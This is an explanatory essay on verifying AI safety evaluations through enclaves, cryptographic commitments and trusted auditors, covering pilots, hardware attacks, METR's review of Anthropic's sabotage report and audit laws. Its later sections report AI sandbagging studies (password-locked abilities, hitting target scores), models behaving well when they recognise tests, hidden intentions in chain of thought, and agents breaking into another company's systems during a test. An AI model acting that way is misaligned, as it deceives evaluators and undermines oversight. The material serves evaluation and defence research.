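*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete scheme in which a developer and an auditor need not trust each other, and customers can later check which model they are using. The auditor, which acts as the evaluator, shares its tasks and code with a regulator beforehand, and the two agree on what the test should contain.

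The first step, *preparation*, is optional. Some enclaves have too little memory for a full model, so the developer may need to test a *quantised* version, in which each weight has fewer digits. An enclave starts from a published software image, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public key. The developer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. The enclave decrypts it, produces the smaller version, hashes both models and signs the pair of hashes. It then returns the smaller model to the developer in encrypted form. The signed statement goes into a public log, so anyone can confirm that the smaller model came from the original.

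For the *audit*, a fresh enclave starts the same way. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the tasks and grading code, each encrypted for the enclave. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave, so that a malicious model or grading program cannot tamper with the rest. The enclave publishes only one combined result, such as 36 of 200, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the audit, then shuts down. The paper's pseudocode passes only those two hashes to the signing step. A working system would also have to sign the result, or someone could publish a false score such as 26 with a genuine attestation.

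The third step is *attested use*. The company serving the model loads it into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. A customer sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a signature linking the model, question, answer and audit result. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show the signed answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

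This is stronger than the "predict, then prove" check, because the signature shows that the certified model gave the answer, not just that it could have. Nobody has to repeat the calculation, so differences in floating-point arithmetic do not matter. But the company has to serve its customers from enclaves all the time, whereas with "predict, then prove" it can wait to produce a proof until somebody asks for one. Customers can also learn about a model by querying it, which Schnabl and colleagues list as a remaining gap.

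One proposal is to run the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that recipients can choose which signature to trust. In the 200-task test, a regulator could require chips from three makers to all report 36, and a forger would then need to break all three. However, every enclave would hold the weights and the tasks, so an attacker could steal them by breaking any one, and each added maker would increase that risk.

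### What the prototype cost and scored

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no graphics processor. They used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks in the enclave and in three other set-ups. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains user messages that may provoke toxic replies.

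| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor, full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU, correct answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum, similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
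| ToxicChat, toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor and about twice as much as the same processor cores without an enclave. The prices in the table support the second figure ($5.80 against $2.61) but not the first. The four cores without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, while the enclave costs about 48 times as much.

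Most of this cost comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The enclave's encryption and isolation slowed the four cores by only about 10%. The price also doubled because part of the rented machine has to remain outside the enclave, so the team needed a machine twice as large. At 1.84 tokens per second, the million tokens of the 200-task test would take more than six days and cost $58. The graphics processor would take about 83 minutes and cost a little over a dollar.

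Graphics processors with enclaves remove most of that gap. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead of such a system to be as little as fivefold. Trask and colleagues (2026) put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, a figure from Nvidia. If that holds for the 200 tasks, the enclave would add about four minutes to the 83 minutes. FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs have a far larger overhead.

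The small differences between the first three columns are consistent with random sampling, since an MMLU score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. The full-precision model scored 7.5 points higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to precision and to the length of text each set-up could take in. They also say the preparation step lets a developer deploy the full model while convincing others that the audit of the quantised one is a valid approximation. The attestation proves where the quantised model came from, but not that the two models perform alike. If the same ratio held for the hazardous tasks, a quantised model that solved 36 would correspond to a full model that solved about 41, which is above the alarm level.

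### GPT-2 and five rows of data

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first test of a graphics-processor enclave between two AI organisations. It worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. The test used no secret material. GPT-2, whose weights were already public, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

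The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Each side kept its material on its own servers and published a mock version with invented contents in the same format. A researcher could write and test the evaluation program on the mock versions without seeing the real material. Both organisations then read the program and its rules on inputs, outputs and running conditions, checked the attestation, and approved the run. The servers sent the material to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave returned the results to the researcher and then shut down.

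The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the model and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving the program. The team concluded that future work should focus on shortening the approval process, and participants asked for something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

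Five rows of data are too few to show much about how a large evaluation would go. The researcher could also see GPT-2's entire architecture, whereas the developer of a proprietary model would want to keep its architecture hidden. Large models run on many graphics processors at once. According to the report, the timing of messages between these processors might reveal something about the model, even if all the messages are encrypted.

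### Gemini and two secret tests

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluations with real secrets on both sides, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on audits of AI companies, tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

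Both evaluations used an H100 and an Intel TDX processor on Google's cloud, with OpenMined's program PySyft managing the exchange. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its tasks and grading code, and both agree to go ahead.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
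3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version of its material for the other to work with. For a model that simply receives and returns text, a standard interface is enough.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with secret passages blacked out.
6. Each party reads the other's code and approves it.
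7. The enclave runs the evaluation and sends the result to one party or both, as agreed.

A developer that can switch off the enclave and receives the result first could blame a bad score on a technical failure and ask for another run. The parties can prevent this by having the enclave send the result to both of them at once. A public log also helps. In *Attestable Audits*, each enclave publishes an attestation to the log when it starts, so an abandoned run leaves an entry without a result.

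### How to approve code with parts blacked out

An enclave protects two parties from each other only if both know what its program will do with their data. If the program is simple, they can read all of it. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer, without revealing their wealth, can agree on a few lines of code that compare two numbers and then delete them. In an AI evaluation, however, the inference code and the grading method may themselves be secret.

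Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that complicated programs consist of simple operations. A secret model architecture is a particular arrangement of additions, multiplications and other functions from public software libraries. The developer can therefore hide parts of its code while a checking program inside the enclave confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list includes arithmetic but no function that sends data over a network. The evaluator learns that the hidden code cannot send the evaluation tasks anywhere, but not what the code computes. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

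This method restricts what leaves the enclave, but it does not show whether the developer has rigged the hidden code. A developer could make its model answer questions about nerve agents badly using only approved arithmetic. The parties would need another way to check that the tested code and weights are the ones customers use, such as attestation during use, as in Schnabl and colleagues' scheme.

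The result can also carry hidden data, because grading code with redacted parts could write pieces of the model's weights into its output. A total score between 0 and 200 can hold less than eight bits, which is harmless. Two hundred transcripts of 5,000 tokens each can hold about two megabytes, at 17 bits per token. That is a tiny part of a large model's weights but more than enough for a developer's secret instructions to the model.

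### Who saw the answers, and what the pilots left open

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses from its evaluation, and its staff judged them. The attestation could therefore cover how the model was run but not how its responses were graded, and a recipient would have to trust AVERI for the score. In the 200-task test, this arrangement would give the evaluator the 36 dangerous solutions. To avoid that, the parties would have to run the grading program inside the enclave and release only the total.

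The pilots tested the procedure, and neither the technical paper nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give any scores. The paper describes several gaps in the protection. Gemini's code uses proprietary functions that do not appear in any public library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

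The operating system inside the enclave was a second gap. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can reproduce it and confirm that the measurement comes from the published source code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

Google was therefore the developer, the owner of the data centre, the supplier of the operating system and the party that verified the attestation. The argument that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to see the prompts is much weaker here, because AVERI wanted to hide them from Google, which controlled everything except the chips. There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts, and they were far less likely to leak into training data by accident than in an ordinary test through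 an API. But the pilots offer less protection against a developer determined to cheat than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. It would be better for a cloud company with no stake in the model to host the evaluation, and for the evaluator to check the attestation itself.

Model size is another obstacle because, according to the paper, leading models are growing beyond a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would need at least thirteen H100s with 80 GB of memory each, while the pilots used one. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of many processors, where the timing problem from the 2024 report would arise. They say the human work of legal agreements and code review already limits such evaluations more than computing does.

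They also speculate that enclaves could help test very advanced models safely, because a model that tampered with its own weights or test environment would change the hash and halt the machine. This seems too optimistic, because the chip measures software only when it loads. The same paper warns that an administrator who logs in could change the code after the enclave has given out its signed hash. A model that found a flaw in the running code could do the same, unless another program kept measuring the software.

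Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MLCommons now offers tests of medical AI models on Google's enclaves, which hide hospitals' patient records from the model's owner and the model's code from the hospitals.

### Published attacks

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues include the software version in every attestation so that users can reject versions with known flaws, and they cite two attacks from 2024 among their reasons.

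The Heckler attack let a malicious cloud operator bypass login checks inside virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, and take control of them. AMD and Intel attributed the problem to the operating-system software rather than their chips, and Linux developers released patches. BadRAM affected SEV-SNP and required brief physical access to the server's memory modules. It let an attacker fake the attestation, so that a machine with altered software still appeared genuine. AMD responded with firmware updates that check the memory when the machine starts.

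Three attacks published in autumn 2025 are harder to repair. All require physical access to the connection between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM broke the protection of Intel's older SGX enclaves and of SEV-SNP. WireTap extracted the key an SGX machine uses to sign its attestations. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from newer servers, including ones with TDX, and its discoverers used them to make programs falsely appear to run under the protection of Nvidia's GPU enclaves. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

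That reply is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and worries mainly about hackers and dishonest administrators. It is less reassuring for AI evaluations, where the party with physical access may have the strongest reason to cheat. The 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues states that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by inspecting the memory, and the pilots relied on TDX. After TEE.fail, that claim holds only if nobody with the right equipment can reach the server. Guards, cameras and locked cabinets can help, but the recipient then also has to trust whoever controls them.

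The harm from a broken enclave depends on which guarantee fails. If an attacker forges a score, the parties can rerun the test on repaired hardware, but if the attacker copies the 200 tasks or the weights, no update can make them secret again. A newly discovered flaw also casts doubt on older certificates, because someone may have known about it before it was published.

### An evaluation room for states that trust no chip maker

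Two rival governments are unlikely to accept a certificate that depends on Intel, AMD or Nvidia, because either might suspect that the other had forced or infiltrated the manufacturer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip.

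Cankaya doubts that anyone could build such a chip soon. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components, and that it would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

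In the proposal, each side instead brings its own computers to a guarded room inside the inspected country's facility. Only a few controlled lines connect the room to the outside. Both sets of computers receive the same data and run the same calculation, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. A false answer from the inspected country's computers would differ from the result on the inspectors' computers. The inspected country could also detect an attempt to send out stolen data through the inspectors' computers, because the message would differ from the agreed result.

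The two sides jointly inspect only the simple parts that control where data can go. One is an optical splitter, made of two fused glass fibres, which copies a signal so that both sides receive exactly the same message. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Another is a data diode, which lets light through in only one direction. The outgoing line needs an extra safeguard, because the inspectors' equipment could hide information in the timing or colour of its light. The inspected country therefore receives each message, converts it into an electrical signal and sends it out as new light at a time it chooses. A splitter returns a copy to the inspectors' equipment, which checks that nobody has altered the message.

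Cankaya designed the room to check what a data centre has been used for. Devices on the data centre's network cables continuously hash the traffic, and the inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some hashes at random, and the inspected country has to bring the matching records into the room, where both sets of computers repeat the work. A government that secretly ran a forbidden model would have to produce records that match the hashes and appear to show only permitted work. Random checks can be enough because being caught even once would expose cheating that the government wants to keep secret.

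Computers in the same room could run the 200 tasks and release the result as "36" or "below 40". Walls, guards, one-way lines and erasing the memory afterwards would protect the model's weights, which the inspectors' computers would have to read unencrypted. As drafted, the system protects secret tasks much less. The inspected country watches everything that comes in, and its own computers would have to read the tasks too. To keep the tasks secret, an evaluator would need similar controls on what those computers could pass to their owners.

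Repeating the calculation exactly is also difficult because the two sides would probably use different chips, which may round differently. Cankaya cites a system that gets identical results from several kinds of Nvidia processor by fixing the order of the additions and using more precise numbers. Without such measures, one side's computers might count 36 and the other's 37, and no result would leave the room.

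Disagreements can leak information. The inspectors could rig their computers to give a wrong answer whenever the model solves task 17, then infer from the missing result that it had done so. Each such fault reveals one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. They would also need a procedure for deciding whether a fault was an accident. Otherwise, a government could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, leaving the system with no deterrent effect, or its rival could treat every malfunction as cheating, and the agreement would soon collapse.

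Cankaya wants the system to use parts already on sale, be ready within weeks or months, and cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. The design still exists only on paper. Cankaya calls the draft's analysis of possible attacks under-developed and asks security experts to find mistakes.

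## Trusted auditors and what only they can judge

A trusted auditor could look at everything in the 200-task test and certify only that the model solved fewer than 40 tasks. This method works for any kind of evaluation, including trials with human participants, and needs no cryptography beyond a signature. An auditor can also judge whether the test was any good, which neither a proof nor a chip can do. But the recipient has to trust the auditor.

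### What the auditor signs

The auditor reads the tasks, runs the test or watches the run, checks the grading and signs

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_A(c_W,\ c_T,\ \text{fewer than 40 solved}),$$

where the commitments $c_W$ and $c_T$ tie the statement to these weights and these tasks.

To believe the statement, the recipient has to think the auditor is competent and independent. A competent auditor notices, for example, that the grading program counts every refusal as a failure, giving a model that can do a task but declines the same mark as one that doesn't know how. An independent auditor would sign "46 solved" as readily as "36 solved". The auditor's discretion matters most to the developer and the evaluator, whose secrets are at stake, but the recipient depends on it too, because a developer who fears leaks will show the auditor less.

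A government institute can have legal powers and does not need the developer's money, but a rival government has little reason to believe it. A private auditor can work across borders, but it usually depends on the developer for access and sometimes for its fee. The parties can also set up a *clean team*, a small group that sees both sides' secrets, is kept separate from the rest of both organisations, and passes on only an agreed summary.

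Several auditors can share the job, with a certificate counting only if all of them sign. Suppose each of three auditors has a 5% chance of signing a false statement and a 5% chance of leaking, all independently. The chance that all three sign a false certificate is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. But a single leak exposes the tasks, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^3$, about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures prevents a single auditor from blocking a true certificate and still keeps the chance of a false one below 1%. The figures for false certificates are too low if the same developer pays all three auditors, because their failures are then not independent.

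### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how far an audit goes. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company. The paper describes Level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all leading models. For the most advanced developers, it sets a near-term goal of Level 2, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word.

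Auditors can rule out important deception by the company only at Level 4, and the paper considers Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Cryptography therefore has one narrow advantage over auditing. A Level 1 auditor may have to take the developer's word that customers use the tested weights, while an enclave can establish this by checking the hash.

Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing access methods from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then have to trust that system. Findings should state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a certificate for the 200 tasks might lapse when the developer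 trains the model further.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. The report judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic removed confidential passages from the public version. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the complete report and published its own verdict the same day in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

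The review began on 20 August, at first with a small group at METR that could not share the material with colleagues, much like a clean team. Besides the full report, Anthropic showed the group a draft of its own internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence for its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed an internal threshold for autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model to quietly lose a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform on a test at any stage of training. METR published the checklist, but Anthropic's answers remain secret.

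Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR judged these redactions by their scope, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found them justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marks every redaction, so readers know that nothing else is missing.

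METR asked Anthropic to summarise one redacted part of the report, on how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and earlier and later models. The final report therefore mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a combined measure of progress in computing power and algorithms. METR considered this estimate and the details of how Opus 4.1 differed to be the only redacted content that mattered to its assessment.

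METR's questions also exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down while still having them. A digital signature would not have revealed the mistake, because Anthropic could have validly signed its first answer.

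METR acknowledges limits to its review. It could not directly verify the effective-compute estimates. It wanted to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistency. Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication, but made no changes. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, and in it METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models is low.

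Similar reviews followed. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Laws and pledges

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first US state to require independent audits of the leading AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits from 1 January 2028 for companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

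The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary material, unredacted, but may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a description of what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The act does not require the auditor to comment on the redactions the way METR did.

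An Illinois audit checks whether a company complies with the act, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The company chooses the thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could confirm that the developer ran the 200 tasks as promised without asking whether 40 is a sensible alarm level.

California has regulated the auditors instead. The law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits needed to comply with state law. They must state in their reports what they did not assess and keep their evidence for ten years, and the state will accept complaints of misconduct. The law does not itself require developers to be audited. A second Californian law creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", according to *Newsom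 Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

The only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Under it, an outside auditor is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

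The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further that month and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team such access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators with different rights to publish.

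OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access to "some of the same internal resources" falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. This criticism seems right, at least for this first phase.

The terms for publishing differ a good deal:

| Auditor and company | What the auditor sees | What the company can keep out of the published report | Source |
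|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 2025 review | Full report, written answers, one interview | Confidential information, after reviewing METR's text | METR |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Internal tools, an office and company laptops for six researchers | Narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may comment on each removal | UA.News |
| SecureBio (biological safety) at Anthropic | Material for narrow reviews | Everything, since publication needs Anthropic's permission | UA.News |
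| Apollo Research at OpenAI, since November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

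### Weak elicitation

Even if an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof establishes that the committed model scored 36 on the committed tasks, the score could be low because the evaluators didn't try very hard to get the model to succeed. Suppose the model has a one-in-ten chance per attempt on 20 of the 164 tasks it failed. Ten more attempts at each would solve about $20 \times (1 - 0.9^{10})$, or 13, of them, raising the total to 49, well above the alarm level.

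Anthropic had written that Opus 4 often makes clear errors on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 samples, might make the model reliable on many software tasks lasting an hour or more. But METR did not think this would be strong evidence of a sabotage risk, because such a set-up is impractical and sabotage would probably take far more ability than hour-long software tasks do. To reach that conclusion, METR had to know what sabotage involves, and no calculation on the test results could have supplied that knowledge.

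The parties can fix the amount of effort in an evaluation by committing cryptographically to the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and an enclave can attest that the run used them. But the attestation would be just as valid for one careless attempt per task as for a hundred careful ones, so someone has to decide how hard a serious attacker would try.

The auditor can also spend an agreed budget trying to beat the developer's score. If the auditor reaches 40, that shows the model can score that high, and an enclave can certify the result. If the auditor fails, the recipient learns only that this auditor did not succeed with this budget. In its checklist, METR addressed a related problem by asking Anthropic to confirm that METR's access was enough to bring out performance comparable to the best seen inside the company.

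### Sandbagging

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities without doing worse on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and got models to aim for a specific score.

A developer could use the same method to build a model with a target score of 36. The proof of its score would be valid. The later check that customers are using the certified weights would also pass, because the password changes only the prompt, not the weights or their hash.

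If somebody later discovers the password, the commitment to the weights still lets them show that the certified model had the hidden ability all along, so the developer cannot claim that it came from a later update. A proof of training could in principle also show that the weights came from a committed set of training data, which an auditor could then search for password examples. But with an overhead like FlashProve's, the proof would take many times as much computing as the training.

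A model might also sandbag without being trained to, and the auditor has to weigh arguments about how likely that is. Anthropic argued that its efforts to make Opus 4 more reliable would have made sandbagging very difficult. METR replied that the report gave too little detail about this training to support the claim. If the training had focused on short tasks, for instance, the model could still have held back on long ones. Anthropic also argued that the model would have few strategic reasons to pretend to be weak, since people give weak models less to do. METR disagreed, because a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

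METR was more worried that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The model could then behave well because it was being tested, and its reasoning would not show this. METR considered this a significant issue but still thought the overall risk was low, based on its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It could not rely on limited abilities when judging a more capable model.

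An auditor who receives only the finished model is unlikely to notice any of this. METR asked Anthropic for evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, which nobody could have found by testing the final weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access throughout development for similar reasons. It notes that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, happened long before outsiders usually test a model.

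### Choosing the best of many runs

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many variants and withhold the disappointing scores gets a misleadingly good result, even if every published number is correct.

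In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would want to publish the lowest score. Suppose a model solves 42 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs. One run has about a 31% chance of scoring below 40. With five runs, the chance that at least one scores below 40 is 84%, and the lowest of 27 runs would average about 32. The developer could honestly prove the result of any of these runs.

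The remedy is to settle the plan before the test and publish a commitment $c_P$ to it. The plan should contain:

- the hashes of the tasks, the grading program and the weights;
- the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts at each task;
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them;
- the alarm level of 40;
- what the parties will publish, whatever the result.

When the developer opens the commitment after the test, anyone can see whether the developer raised the alarm level to 50 or dropped two of five runs. If no part of the plan is secret, the parties can publish it instead of using a commitment.

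Choosing the rule for combining runs still takes judgement. The parties might take the highest of five runs as a precaution, since the concern is what the model can do at its best. With the same standard deviation, a model that solves 36 tasks on average would then score about 42, which would set off the alarm. The parties therefore have to choose the rule and the alarm level together.

A dishonest developer could publish commitments to twenty plans and open only the convenient one. To prevent this, a public register should number every commitment, and the developer should have to explain each one it leaves unopened. If the tasks stay secret and run only in enclaves that log every start, the developer also cannot practice on them. It could still write similar tasks, test many variants of its model on them in private, and submit the one that scores lowest. An auditor inside the company can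 look for this by questioning employees and reading internal test records.

Companies can be selective about whole audits too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which participating developers could drop out silently at any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A developer could not have left unnoticed if it had announced its participation beforehand, which requires no cryptography.

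### Tests that do not measure the danger

Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to protect two kinds of validity. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and *ecological validity* if its results carry over to real conditions. If the 200 tasks are textbook questions about toxic chemicals, 36 correct answers show that the model has learned some chemistry, but little about whether it could help an untrained person whose reaction has failed.

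METR's review contains two disputes of this kind. Anthropic counted the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as one sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because how easily a model can be tricked has little to do with how capable it is.

The other dispute concerned Anthropic's auditing methods. To test them, researchers trained a model to misbehave in a known way, and auditors found the fault. But METR pointed out that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The auditors' success is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would catch something rare or subtle. In both disputes, the conclusion would not follow even if the data were accurate.

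The Illinois act's definition of danger excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. If 30 of the 36 solved tasks have answers in any university library, the score of 36 greatly overstates the danger as the act defines it.

Cryptography can support expert judgement here but not replace it. Three chemists could sign ratings of each task's relevance, and the evaluator could prove that 180 of the 200 tasks were each approved by at least two of them. The recipient would still have to trust the chemists' judgement.

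### Objections to auditors

The most familiar objection to trusted auditors is that the developers they audit pay them. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still hires its auditor each year and can replace one that was too strict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. The article also cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

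Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, all developers could pay into a fund run by a public body that assigns the auditors. This would address the problem more directly than rules about individual contracts.

An auditor can also become too close to the company without improper payment. Staff may hope for a job there, and an organisation that depends on access may avoid upsetting the company that grants it. California's law forbids auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, so the final version looks like a step backwards.

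Auditors also cannot learn much from a company's employees unless those employees feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

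Any auditor might leak confidential information, a risk companies already accept with financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Reading rooms and bans on copying reduce the risk, but an auditor who may not take notes will find it harder to notice when figures in different parts of a document contradict each other.

The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check an auditor's work without seeing the secrets themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That helps, but a rival government may not trust this body either.

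It is better to ask the auditor to judge only what a machine cannot establish. An enclave would run the model on the 200 tasks, count the ones it solved and sign the total. The auditor would read the tasks, the plan and a sample of the transcripts, and investigate how the developer trained the model. The auditor would then sign a separate statement that the tasks are relevant, that the elicitation was adequate and that the auditor found no sign of sandbagging. Both signatures would cover the same commitment $c_P$.

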